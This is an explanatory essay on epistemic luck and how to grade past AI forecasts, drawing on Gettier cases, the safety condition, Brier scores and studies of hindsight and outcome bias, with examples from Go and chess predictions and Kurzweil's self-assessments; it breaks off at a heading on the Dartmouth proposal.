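# Epistemic luck and being right for the wrong reasons about AI progress

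## What it means to be right by luck

Epistemic luck is luck that bears on whether a person's belief is true or counts as knowledge. Philosophers have studied it since the 1960s, mostly through short invented stories about coins, clocks and sheep. It also matters when learning from past forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI), which people have made since the field began in the 1950s. Some forecasts were right although the arguments for them were wrong, and some well-argued ones missed, so a reader who looks only at the outcomes may trust the wrong forecasters.

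For example, Feng-hsiung Hsu (2007), in *Cracking Go*, predicted that a machine could play the board game Go at the level of a world champion within ten years. He had helped build Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and he expected the same method to work for Go. That method was brute force, a search through enormous numbers of possible move sequences on very fast hardware.

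Hsu's date held up, but his argument for brute force did not. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. AlphaGo relied on neural networks that had learned which moves look promising and who is winning, and these steered a search far more selective than brute force. Google's *AlphaGo* (2016), the post that announced the program, states that traditional brute force had no chance in Go and that experts had expected to wait at least another ten years. Hsu was therefore closer on the date than those experts, even though his argument failed. A blog reply to him, Numenware's *Can the Game of Go Be Cracked by Brute Force?*, had already suggested a better route through Monte Carlo methods, which judge a position by playing out many games from it. AlphaGo's search belonged to that family.

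### Gettier's cases

For a long time most philosophers held that a person knows something when they believe it, the belief is true, and they have good reason for it. The last condition was meant to exclude lucky guesses. Edmund Gettier's three-page paper *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963) showed that it does not exclude every kind of luck. Gettier made two modest assumptions. A person can have good reason to believe something false, and a person who has good reason for a belief also has good reason for whatever they correctly deduce from it. He then told a story about a man called Smith.

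1. Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket.
2. Smith therefore believes that Jones will get the job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket.
3. He deduces that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket.
4. In fact Smith himself gets the job. He also happens to have ten coins in his own pocket, though he has never counted them.

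The conclusion in step 3 is true, and Smith believes it with good reason, but almost all philosophers agree with Gettier that he did not know it. The coins in Smith's own pocket make it true, but he was relying on the coins in Jones's. The second case also involves a coincidence. Smith has strong but misleading evidence that Jones owns a Ford. He picks a city at random and concludes that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones is driving a rented car, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems*, all such cases combine good but fallible evidence with some odd circumstance that makes the belief true anyway.

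The Go forecast has the same structure as the first story. Hsu believed that a brute-force machine would play like a champion within ten years, which implies that some machine would. The narrower belief was false, but the broader one came true because of neural networks, which he had not considered in his reasoning. AI forecasts are prone to this kind of accident because they usually predict a result without specifying the method, so a forecaster who expects one method to work is still right when a different one does.

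Smith had good reason for his false belief, but the critic at Numenware thought Hsu's argument for brute force was weak when it appeared. If the critic was right, Hsu was more like a guesser than like Smith.

The other qualification is that a false premise can sometimes be close enough to the truth to support knowledge. In an example from the philosopher Peter Klein, which appears in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck*, he believes he has an appointment on Monday because he remembers his secretary telling him so on Friday, but the secretary actually told him on Thursday. Klein holds that he still knows about the appointment, because the true part of his memory, that the secretary told him, is enough by itself. Hsu's premise was also partly true, since AlphaGo did search and use a great deal of hardware. But programs that searched without neural networks like AlphaGo's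 were still playing at amateur strength in 2015, so the true part could not have supported the forecast by itself.

### Veritic and evidential luck

Mylan Engel introduced the standard vocabulary in 1992. A person has veritic luck when, given their evidence, it is only by chance that their belief is true. A person has evidential luck when they are lucky to get their evidence but, given that evidence, it is no accident that their belief is true. Engel argued that only veritic luck rules out knowledge, and most philosophers who have since written on the subject agree that veritic luck does.

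Carter's *A Problem for Pritchard's Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology* describes two friends who predict whether it will rain in a week. One studies the weather data and weighs expert opinion. The other shakes a snow globe and reads the pattern of the flakes. Both correctly predict rain, but the friend with the snow globe is right only by veritic luck. The equivalent in AI forecasting would be someone who predicted in 2007 that a program would beat a Go champion in 2016, on the grounds that 2016 would be a Year of the Monkey.

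Engel illustrates evidential luck with a bank robbery. The robber's mask slips for a moment, and the teller sees that he is the president of the bank. She was lucky to look up just then, but she knows who robbed her. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European Go champion, in October 2015, but Google did not publish the result until the following January. Suppose that a scientist happened to be asked to review the paper in between, and forecast from it that a program would beat one of the top professionals well within ten years. Her colleagues, who had not seen the paper, might call her lucky. Like the teller, she was lucky to get the evidence, but given what the paper contained, she was not right by luck.

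A harder case comes from Gilbert Harman. Jill reads a true newspaper report that a political leader has been assassinated. Everyone else has seen a false denial on television, and Jill would have seen it too if she had turned on the TV as usual. Engel says Jill knows about the assassination because her evidence was accurate. Hamid Vahid says she does not, because she could easily have lost her justification. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Vahid's rule would also deny knowledge to the bank teller, who could just as easily have kept her eyes on the cash drawer, and this seems a good reason to side with Engel. A forecaster could be in Jill's position if she stuck to a good argument only because she never read a confident but mistaken report that would have changed her mind.

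### The modal account and the safety condition

These definitions leave open what makes something "a matter of luck". Duncan Pritchard's *Anti-luck epistemology and the Gettier problem* (2015) defines luck using possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might have gone. A world is close if little would have to change to reach it from the actual one. An event is lucky if it happens in the actual world but not in a wide class of close worlds where the relevant starting conditions are the same. A lottery win is lucky because the same ticket loses in most worlds where the balls fall a little differently, while the sunrise is not lucky because it happens in every close world.

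Pritchard defines luck by how easily things could have turned out otherwise, rather than by the simpler measure of low probability. He compares a lottery ticket with a bet, at about the same odds, that he will win the next Olympic 100 metres. People who lose the lottery can call it bad luck, because they would have won if the balls had fallen slightly differently. Nobody who lost the bet on Pritchard would call it bad luck, because a great deal about the world would have to change before he won. Luck also comes in degrees, so someone a sniper misses by an inch is luckier than someone the sniper misses by a yard.

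When the event is a person getting something right, this account yields a condition on knowledge called safety. A belief is safe if, formed in the same way, it could not easily have been false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* reports that Timothy Williamson and Ernest Sosa allow no false belief in any close world, while Pritchard allows a few in worlds that are close but not very close. The Year of the Monkey forecast fails both versions, because if the AlphaGo project had begun a year or two later, the same reasoning would have produced the same belief, and it would have been false.

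Hsu's forecast is harder to classify, as an objection by Avram Hiller and Ram Neta shows. They alter Gettier's second case so that Smith, misled about the Ford, concludes that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown will not win a Grammy. Brown has no musical talent, so he wins no Grammy in any close world. Smith's belief could not easily have been false, but he is still right only by accident, because he knows nothing about Brown's singing. If several laboratories had been on course by 2010 to master Go, so that one of them would have done it by 2017 in nearly any close world, Hsu's forecast would count as safe, even though brute force would have played no part in the success.

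Pritchard could reply to this, because his test covers more than the one belief in question. He imagines someone who flips a coin to decide whether to accept a mathematical statement and ends up accepting a true one. That statement could not have been false, but the coin could easily have led the person to accept a different statement that was. The test is therefore whether the same basis produces any false beliefs in close worlds. Confidence in brute force produced one in the actual world, the belief that a machine built like Deep Blue would be the one to reach champion level. Applying this test to real forecasts requires checking whether the forecaster's method would still have worked if history had gone slightly differently.

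### Philosophers who think knowledge can be lucky

Some philosophers reject the assumption that knowledge excludes luck. Peter Baumann argues that there is lucky knowledge, first on an everyday notion of luck and then on the modal and probabilistic notions. Stephen Hetherington defends what he calls the Knowing Luckily Proposal, on which a person can know something and be lucky to know it. According to a review of his book *Knowledge and the Gettier Problem* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he suspects that so many of his colleagues disagree because they have a hidden commitment to infallibilism, the view that knowledge requires reasons that could not have misled, and because they call their verdicts "intuitive" too readily.

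Neta and Guy Rohrbaugh describe a case that does trouble the majority view. A person drinks a glass of pure water and judges that it is pure. Someone beside her has just won a lottery, and would have slipped a tasteless poison into the glass if the ticket had lost. The drinker's judgement could very easily have been false, but it seems natural to say that she knows the water is pure. Pritchard denies that she knows, but concedes that she deserves as much credit for being right as she would in ordinary circumstances, because the danger never went beyond what might have happened. A forecaster can be in the same position if she reasons well and events take the course she expected, but it later emerges that the company came within a day of cancelling the project.

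This argument matters little for judging forecasts. Hetherington and his opponents can agree that Smith had no idea why his conclusion was true, and they differ over whether he had knowledge. Someone deciding whether to rely on a forecaster's next prediction needs to know whether the forecaster understood why earlier predictions came true, but doesn't need to settle whether a lucky correct belief counts as knowledge.

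### Four combinations

Here, a forecast is a hit if it came true, judged against a stated event and date, and a miss if it did not. Its reasoning is sound if the evidence of the time supported its premises and its steps followed. (In logic, a sound argument must have true premises.) These two distinctions give four categories, and forecasts about the game of Go provide examples of each.

| | Hit | Miss |
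|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning | The reviewer who had read the AlphaGo paper and expected an early win over a top professional | An expert in 2015 who saw programs still playing like amateurs and expected at least ten more years |
| Unsound reasoning | The forecaster who chose 2016 because it was a Year of the Monkey | The critics who, as Hsu recalled, inferred from programs' losses to novices that none would ever trouble the best players |

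The box for sound reasoning and a hit also includes Smith, who had good reasons for a true conclusion but was right by accident. So a judge who finds good reasoning behind a correct forecast still has to ask whether the reasoning had anything to do with the result. How much credit each box deserves is another question, and philosophers have separate theories about it.

### Why forecasts are a hard case

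Nearly all the examples so far concern plain beliefs, such as that a sheep is in the field or that Jones owns a Ford. Forecasts differ because they are about the future and careful forecasters state them as probabilities.

The safety condition is hard to apply to predictions. If the world is not deterministic, any statement about next year has some chance of turning out false, and if every such chance counted as a close world, nobody would know anything about next year. Williamson answers that closeness does not follow probability, and that a world may be distant because events in it break a relevant trend. John Hawthorne and Maria Lasonen-Aarnio examined the alternative, that closeness follows high chances, and found an odd result: a person could know each of many predictions separately but not know that all of them would come true, because small chances of error add up. This matters for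 any forecast of AI that describes a long chain of events. Williamson's answer helps forecasters who extend a trend only if the trend could not easily have broken.

It is harder to say what it means for a probability to be right by luck. Suppose someone in 2014 gave a 30 per cent chance that a computer would be champion at Go by 2017. The match against Lee Sedol, which the computer won, could not have made that estimate true or false. MacFarlane (2019) examines this difficulty in *On Probabilistic Knowledge*, his comments on a book by Sarah Moss, who argues that degrees of belief can amount to knowledge. The test of safety is whether a belief would have been false had the world been a little different. But a probability like the Go estimate depends on the information a person has, and it is unclear what it would mean for it to be true or false in another world. Moss proposes a translation: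 "60 per cent likely that Jones smokes" is true at a world if that world is 60 per cent likely to be one where Jones smokes. MacFarlane doubts that the translation can handle more complicated statements.

He adds a puzzle about a fair coin that has landed out of sight. I seem to know that heads is 50 per cent likely. Once I look, I will know that heads is either certain or impossible. But people can know only what is true, so it is hard to see how both beliefs could be knowledge. The same puzzle arises for a forecaster who gave an event a 30 per cent chance in 2014 and reads the result in 2016.

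A forecaster can still reach the right probability by luck. MacFarlane accepts that Gettier's stories have counterparts for partial belief, and one is easy to construct for AI. Suppose a forecaster misreads a chart of Go programs' ratings, makes an arithmetical slip in the opposite direction, and arrives at the same number that a careful reader of the chart would have given. No later event could expose the accident, because nothing is wrong with the number. It can be found only in the forecaster's working, which consists largely of plain beliefs, such as Hsu's belief that brute force would work for Go as it had for chess. Those beliefs can be false, or true by accident, whatever probability the forecaster puts on the result.

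## Settling what was predicted and whether it happened

Most forecasts combine an event, a date and a mechanism, which is how the forecaster expects the event to happen. A judge who marks each part separately can record that Hsu's Go forecast was right about the event and the date but wrong about the mechanism, rather than having to call the whole forecast right or wrong.

Forecasters often leave out part of a prediction or state it loosely, so the judge has to restate the claim before checking it. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, call this extracting a falsifiable prediction, meaning one that an observation could show to be wrong. They mention a paper that predicted an AI "Omega point" in 2040. A judge can't check that prediction without working out what would count as an Omega point and, more importantly, what would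 not.

A harder example is the philosopher J. R. Lucas's argument that AI is impossible because a machine could never recognise the truth of a particular logical statement about itself. Lucas set no limit on what a machine could do, so nothing a machine did could refute him. Armstrong and colleagues take from his argument the weaker prediction that self-reference will cause trouble for advanced AI. They warn that restating a claim makes it easy to cheat, by strengthening it until it is false or weakening it until it is safe, depending on whether one is a critic or an admirer. They advise looking for the most reasonable testable version.

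### Three forecasts of a chess champion

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, made one of the field's earliest dated forecasts in an address that Simon gave in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. The address was published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), and Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints its main passages. Simon and Newell predicted that within ten years a digital computer would be the world's chess champion, "unless the rules bar it from competition", a computer would prove an important new mathematical theorem, and a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. They also predicted that within ten years most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements about them.

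They expected these results to come from heuristic programming, in which a computer uses rules of thumb where no systematic procedure is practical. They believed that people also solve problems this way, and that a computer could simulate them doing it.

The date of the address puts the deadline at 14 November 1967. A chess player whose recollection appears in Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* places the speech in 1956, a year too early. The error does not matter here, but it would in a closer case. The player also recalls that the forecast rested on a chess program by Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw, and that he laughed at it because he knew too much about chess.

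The music prediction is hard to judge because it was so loosely defined. In the same address, Simon reported that a computer at the University of Illinois was already composing, and that a competent judge had told him the result was aesthetically interesting. A lenient reader could have counted the prediction as fulfilled on the day he made it. His largest claim was that in a "visible future" machines would handle the whole range of problems to which people have applied their minds. He gave no deadline for that, so the claim could never be counted as late.

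In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter speculated that no program would be able to beat everyone at chess if chess was all it could do. He thought such a champion would have general intelligence, and might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and preferred to talk about poetry. The forecast has no date, but it specifies what kind of program a champion would have to be, so a champion that could only play chess would refute it whenever it appeared.

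The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted in his book *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990) that a computer would defeat all human players at chess, but accounts differ over the date he gave. An extract published under the name of Kurzweil Technologies says "within the next one or two decades", that is, between 2000 and 2010. Reason's *Programs for the Future*, a review of the book, gives the forecast as within 15 years. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Human' machines*, published after the match that settled the question, gives it as by 1998, as does Kurzweil (2010) in *How My Predictions Are Faring*. The extract refers back to an earlier discussion, so the book may contain more than one version. Kurzweil attributes his forecast to what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which holds that the price and performance of computing improve exponentially. Readers also disagree about the date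 that the roboticist Hans Moravec gave for machines as capable as people.

Deep Blue, a specialised chess computer according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*, won its six-game match against Kasparov in May 1997 by the brute force that Hsu later recommended for Go. A Washington Examiner commentary recalls the first game of an earlier match, in 1996, when Deep Blue spent two moves capturing a stray pawn while its king was under fierce attack. No human player would have dared to do this, but Deep Blue won the game. In *ROBOT*, Moravec (1998) charted the rise in chess programs' ratings from 800 in 1956 to over 2700 in 1997. He credited a handful of good ideas, openings and endings worked out in advance, careful scoring of positions, and especially a ten-millionfold increase in the number of move sequences that machines could explore.

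| | Event | Date | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957 | Hit, but arguable | Miss by almost thirty years | Mostly a miss |
| Hofstadter, 1979 | Hit, since he allowed that some program might beat anyone | None given | Miss |
| Kurzweil, 1990 | Hit | Hit, or slightly early | Mostly a hit |

Several of these marks need defending. Deep Blue never became world champion, because its match against Kasparov was not for the title. Simon and Newell's clause about the rules seems to cover that, but it does not excuse their date, because no program of the 1960s was strong enough for the rules to matter. In 1968 David Levy, an International Master (the rank below grandmaster), bet that no computer would beat him in the next ten years, and he won the bet.

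A defender of Simon and Newell could also argue that they were partly right about how a computer would win at chess. *The Chess Master and the Computer*, in The New York Review of Books, puts the number of possible chess games at 10 to the power of 120, far too many for any machine to search. Deep Blue therefore had to stop at some depth and estimate who was ahead using rules of thumb, which Simon would have recognised as heuristics. But he and Newell expected the win to come from programs that imitated human problem solving, and Moravec thought the most important improvement was in the amount of search, so they seem to deserve partial credit at most.

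How to grade Kurzweil's forecast depends on what he meant by its date. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who grades his own 2018 forecasts every year, avoids this ambiguity by writing "by" or "no earlier than" in front of his dates, and both when he means a window. A "by" forecast fails if the date passes without the event, and a "no earlier than" forecast fails if the event comes sooner. If Kurzweil meant "by 2010", he was right. If he meant a window from 2000 to 2010, he was wrong, because Deep Blue won three years too early. He was right under the other readings, but "by 1998" would deserve more credit because it is much more precise.

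Kurzweil also predicted that people would respond to a computer champion by thinking less of chess. Twenty years later he wrote that Deep Blue's win had helped people see that a "thinking machine" was not a contradiction in terms. He gave no measure of public opinion for either claim, so nobody can check whether they were right.

### When the forecast is a probability

Kasparov's own forecast is easier to judge. When asked at a press conference in January 1988 whether a computer would defeat a grandmaster before 2000, he answered "No way" (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990). By the end of 1989 two machines from Carnegie Mellon University, Hitech and Deep Thought, had beaten well-regarded grandmasters. Taken literally, his answer gave this a probability of zero, so one defeat was enough to refute it, whereas a forecast of 10 or 60 per cent would have been compatible with either outcome.

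Anyone settling a prediction should first check whether a percentage in it expresses the predictor's confidence. In 1950 Alan Turing predicted that by about 2000 a computer would be able to pass for human with some 30 per cent of its questioners. The 30 per cent is part of the predicted event, and Turing did not say how likely he thought that event was. According to Kurzweil, a chatbot called Elbot fooled three of twelve judges in a 2008 contest, one fewer than it needed to reach 30 per cent, so Turing's event had not quite happened by then.

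The usual way to grade a probability forecast is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is a perfect score and 1 is the worst. Suppose that in 1990 Ann gave a 10 per cent chance, and Ben a 60 per cent chance, that a computer would beat the world chess champion in a match by the end of 1997. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov that year, so Ann scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 and Ben scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. If no computer had won by then, Ann would have scored 0.01 and Ben 0.36.

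Ann's score is bad, but it does not show that she made an error. Suppose the chance really was 10 per cent. Before the match she could expect a score of 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09. If she had rounded her estimate down to zero, she could have expected 0.10, and if she had copied Ben, 0.34. In general, when the true chance is q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

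This is lowest when p equals q, so forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe. The second term comes from the uncertainty of the event, which no forecaster can remove. An honest and accurate forecaster who says 10 per cent will still score 0.81 one time in ten.

Deep Blue's win is still evidence against Ann's figure. The win was six times as likely if Ben's figure was right, so someone who had thought the two figures equally plausible should now favour Ben's by six to one. A judge would need many of Ann's forecasts to show that her probabilities are generally too low. If they are accurate, about one in ten of the events to which she gives 10 per cent should happen. If four out of ten did, she could blame bad luck, but an accurate forecaster would see four or more in only about one in eighty such sets of ten.

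That calculation assumes that the events are independent. A commenter on Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines someone making a thousand predictions about computer performance in consecutive minutes. Nearly all of these predictions would come true or fail together. Many AI forecasts depend on the same trend in computing, so ten correct forecasts may provide little more evidence than one.

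### Who does the marking

Kurzweil attached no probabilities to the predictions for 2009 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), so a judge can only decide how far each one came true. He marked them himself in 2010, rating 115 of the 147 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. He counted the first two groups as correct, for a score of 86 per cent.

Armstrong and colleagues gave the same book to nine volunteers. They broke the predictions into 172 statements, which each volunteer marked in a random order on a five-point scale. A statement passed if it was true by 2011, which allowed two years' grace. They stressed to the volunteers that a prediction had to be useful to someone planning their future in 1999, not merely impressive in hindsight. Of the 531 marks, 27 per cent were "true" and 15 per cent "weakly true", which gives Kurzweil a combined score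 of 42 per cent. Another 14 per cent were "weakly false" and 32 per cent "false", and the volunteers could not classify the remaining 11 per cent.

Other graders gave Kurzweil lower scores. In a separate test, volunteers from a site called Youtopia judged 30 per cent of his predictions true or weakly true, though that test was not blinded or randomised. Dan Luu graded a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions, which an admirer had cited as proof of 86 per cent accuracy, and found 7 per cent of them accurate.

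Much of the gap comes from how each marker interpreted the wording. Kurzweil had predicted that personal computers would commonly be "embedded in clothing and jewelry", and he marked this correct because people carried phones in their pockets and clipped iPods to their blouses. He also passed his prediction that computer databases would hold lifetime patient records. The survey he cites found that only 38.4 per cent of American physicians used even a partial electronic system, but he pointed out that he had not said the practice would be common. He had, however, said that diagnosis would "almost always" involve a pattern-recognition system. He conceded that it did not, and marked that prediction partially correct.

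He marked at least one prediction correct even though, by his own account, it was partly wrong about the cause. He had predicted that "bioengineered treatments" would reduce the toll from cancer and heart disease, and he counted this as correct because death rates had fallen. But he gave better imaging as a major reason for the fall in cancer deaths, and wrote that the results of the new gene-based drugs would show up only in later statistics.

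Markers also disagree about what counts as one prediction. Kurzweil divided his forecasts into 108 predictions in an earlier review and later into 147. In the comments on *Assessing Kurzweil*, a volunteer cites the prediction that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. He marked the first half false and the second half true, giving Kurzweil one out of two. A judge who treated the sentence as a single prediction would have marked it false. Another marker, who gave Kurzweil a score of 10 to 20 per cent, required every part of a prediction to be right and thought that marking sentence by sentence would have raised the score.

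Kurzweil could object that the volunteers had their facts wrong and did not know how far some of the technology had spread. A commenter suggests testing this by showing volunteers his defence of each mark and counting how many they change. The volunteers' 42 per cent is probably a fairer estimate of his accuracy than his own 86 per cent, but it is not exact, since nobody seems to have run this test.

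Armstrong and colleagues still regard 42 per cent as impressive, because many of the predictions were specific. They admit that hindsight bias makes it very hard to judge how difficult a prediction was once the answer is known. They advise readers to trust Kurzweil's model of exponential trends more than his personal judgement, because someone who overrates his past predictions this much is not making good use of feedback.

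A follow-up in 2020 applied the same scale to the book's predictions for 2019. Thirty-four volunteers made 3,078 assessments of 105 statements. About 24 per cent of the marks were "true" or "weakly true", and half were plainly "false", a much worse result than for 2009. Five statements, mostly about lifelike virtual contact with other people, were rejected by everyone who marked them. The statement rated most accurate was that the human underclass would continue to be an issue. The result also depended on when the predictions were marked. Kurzweil had expected most teaching and most meetings to be held remotely, which was false in 2019 but came true a few months later because of a pandemic.

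A hit rate means little without knowing roughly how hard the forecasts were, as the rating for the underclass statement shows. Luu gave the economist Bryan Caplan 100 per cent, but explained that Caplan mostly made very conservative predictions, often by betting against people who had made rash ones.

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, also grades its own predictions, and its record is more believable than Kurzweil's. Each edition ends with about ten forecasts for the next twelve months, which the team grades in the next edition. By 2026 the team had graded 69 forecasts as 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses, a hit rate of 48 per cent, or 57 per cent if a partial counts as half. It called a third of its own forecasts misses, while Kurzweil called 2 per cent of his wrong. The team writes each forecast with a threshold and a deadline, never edits the wording after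 publication, and prints a reason for every grade so that readers can dispute it.

The team acknowledges that it still has an interest in the result, and being able to mark forecasts as partial gives it room to be generous. If every partial were counted as a hit, the hit rate would be 67 per cent. Five of the ten forecasts from the 2025 edition were marked partial, compared with 8 of the 59 before them. The 2025 forecasts may have been closer calls, or the marking may have become more lenient. A reader would have to check the published reasons to find out.

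Most of the team's misses were mistakes of timing. In 2018 it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip makers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. It marked this a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls. Kurzweil regards a prediction for 2010 as "essentially correct" if it comes true in 2013. Some leeway is reasonable for a forecast made ten years ahead, but the same leeway would make a one-year forecast almost impossible to fail. The judge should therefore set the leeway in proportion to the length of the forecast, before looking at the outcome.

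The team also gives the same partial grade to predictions that got the event right but its size wrong, predictions that got the trend right but expected it from the wrong company, and predictions of a threshold that progress approached but did not cross. Separate marks for event, date and mechanism would preserve those differences.

Scores for individual topics can also be misleading, because each topic has few forecasts. In an analysis of the forecasts from 2018 to 2024, the team scored 63 per cent on research and 38 per cent on investment, and concluded that it was better at predicting technology than deals. But it had made only four investment forecasts. If one of the two misses had been a hit, the investment score would also have been 63 per cent.

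## Judging the reasoning by what was known at the time

Knowing whether a forecast came true makes it harder to assess the argument for it, because the result, which the forecaster did not have, changes how the evidence of the time looks. Psychologists distinguish two errors. Hindsight bias is the tendency to believe, after an event, that it was more predictable than it was. Outcome bias is the tendency to rate the quality of a decision or argument by how things turned out. A judge can avoid hindsight bias and still show outcome bias, for example by agreeing that a patient had a 92 per cent chance of surviving an operation and then calling the decision to operate bad because he died.

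### Hindsight bias

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff 2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper) describes three experiments with students in Israel. In the first, students read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as Britain's war with the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. The passage on that war gave points on both sides. The Gurkhas were few, but they were brave and the mountains suited their raiding tactics, and the British officers learned caution only after some sharp defeats. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence saying how the event had really ended, and each was given a different outcome, so three of them received a false report. Everyone then estimated how likely each of the four outcomes had been, given the passage.

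Students who had no report gave a British victory a 34 per cent chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57 per cent. Across the events, a report raised the estimate for the reported outcome in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points, whether or not the report was true. Reports also changed which facts seemed important. Students who believed the British had won rated the relevance of the officers' new caution at 5.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 among those who believed the Gurkhas had won.

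The students could reply that a result is some evidence of what had been likely. Fischhoff accepts this for events that recur, since someone who has seen several similar wars should learn from the next one. But the reply does not work for his other two experiments, because the result of a war is no evidence of what people who never heard it would have guessed. In one experiment, he asked students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and the reported outcome still gained 9.2 points. In the other, he asked them to guess the answers of students elsewhere who had not heard the outcome, and the reported outcome gained 8.7 points.

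People also misremember their own forecasts. Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to predict what would happen on President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. Later, the same people recalled giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. Armstrong and colleagues therefore advise using only the prediction as its author wrote it at the time and ignoring later clarifications.

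Attempts to repeat the 1975 study have had mixed results. FORRT's replication-tracking page, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists three. One, with 890 participants, found a clear bias in the experiment where people try to ignore the outcome. The other two, from 2024 and 2025, failed to reproduce Fischhoff's finding. The bias may be weaker or less regular than 24 comparisons out of 24 would suggest, but guarding against it takes a judge little effort.

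### Outcome bias

In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Baron and Hershey told people the probabilities in order to find an effect that hindsight bias could not explain. Twenty undergraduates rated 15 medical decisions from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a 55-year-old man had chest pain, and a bypass operation would relieve it and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8 per cent of patients died from the operation. His physician chose to operate. Students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across pairs of cases that differed only in the result, students rated the successful version higher 44 per cent of the time and the failed version higher 9 per cent.

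Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students afterwards whether the outcome should have counted. Seven said no, but all seven had shown the bias.

Another of their experiments is closer to judging a forecaster. They asked 111 students, all taking Baron's course on thinking and decision making, to imagine a fellow student who chose between two decks of cards on behalf of both of them. A red card would win each of them $20. Half the cards in the ordinary deck were red, and nobody knew the proportion in the mystery deck. In two versions the fellow student chose the mystery deck first and then switched to the ordinary one, winning both draws in one version and losing both in the other.

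The loser made the better decision by leaving the mystery deck. The winner should have stayed, because drawing a red card is evidence that the deck has many red cards. If every proportion of red cards was equally likely at the start, the chance of drawing red again had risen to about two-thirds. But of the 29 students who read about the winner, 13 became more willing to let that person choose for them and one became less willing. Of the 29 who read about the loser, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

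Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people online. Each person saw only one version, so nobody could repeat an earlier answer to be consistent. Participants rated the decision 1.78 on average after a success and 0.68 after a failure. This gap is larger than the one in 1988, but the designs differ, which makes the two hard to compare, and the team used only one medical scenario.

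Most of the online participants thought the outcome ought to count, so their ratings may express a principle they would defend. But the 44 people who thought it should not count also rated the decision higher after a success than after a failure (1.71 against 0.96), so accepting the rule is evidently not enough to make people follow it.

### Luck on the pitch and the court

Football provides a natural experiment, because a shot that hits the post can bounce either way. Gauriot and Page (2019), in *Fooled by Performance Randomness*, compared shots that went in off the post or crossbar with shots that bounced away. According to their article in The Conversation, 2,387 of these shots went in and 10,679 did not, and they matched each goal with failed shots taken from within 45 centimetres of the same place. They found no visible difference in how well the two groups of players had performed,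 but journalists gave the scorers much higher match ratings, and coaches gave them more playing time in the next match. UTS (2019), Page's university, adds that a lucky goal helped most when it was critical to the match and when the player was not yet established.

Professional basketball coaches treat their own decisions in the same way. *The Blame Game*, a Behavioral Scientist article by one of the researchers, reports on more than 20,000 NBA games. Coaches were 17 per cent more likely to change their starting line-up after a close loss than after a close win, although teams that lose by one point do about as well in their next five games as teams that win by one. *Replication* (2023) found the same pattern in women's and college basketball and in American football, though the pattern had weakened over time in some cases.

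A deadline can arbitrarily make one forecaster right and another wrong. Suppose that in 1990 two people extended the same chart of chess ratings, and one predicted that a computer would beat the world champion in a match by the end of 1996, while the other gave a deadline of the end of 1997. Kasparov beat Deep Blue in 1996 and lost to it in 1997. Only the second forecaster was right, but their arguments were nearly identical and deserve nearly the same grade.

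### When the result is fair evidence

Baron and Hershey accept that results can be useful evidence when a judge knows less than the decider did. The students in their experiments knew everything relevant that the decider knew, so the outcome should not have affected their judgments. Outside the laboratory, judges rarely know that much, so a good result is evidence that the decider had good information. Similarly, someone who knows only that a space shuttle exploded may reasonably begin by suspecting a bad decision. Results matter even more when deciders have a motive to misrepresent what they knew.

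Suppose a forecaster publishes a date for some advance in AI but no argument. A judge thinks she is equally likely to have a good model, which would be right 60 per cent of the time, or to be guessing, which would be right 20 per cent of the time. If the date proves correct, the probability that she has a good model rises from 50 to 75 per cent, since 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. If it proves wrong, the probability falls to a third. If she had published the model, the judge could examine it directly and would learn much less from the result.

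Many AI forecasts fall between these cases. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of an expert who expects AI when computers reach a certain level of power, and who uses Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, to find the date. Readers can check the growth rate but have to trust the expert about the level, so the forecast's outcome is fair evidence about whether the expert was right about the level.

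A wrong forecast is also a good reason to reread the argument and look for a flaw. The flaw should count against the forecaster only if people could have seen it at the time. The best evidence that they could is that a critic pointed it out before the result was known.

### The Dartmouth proposal

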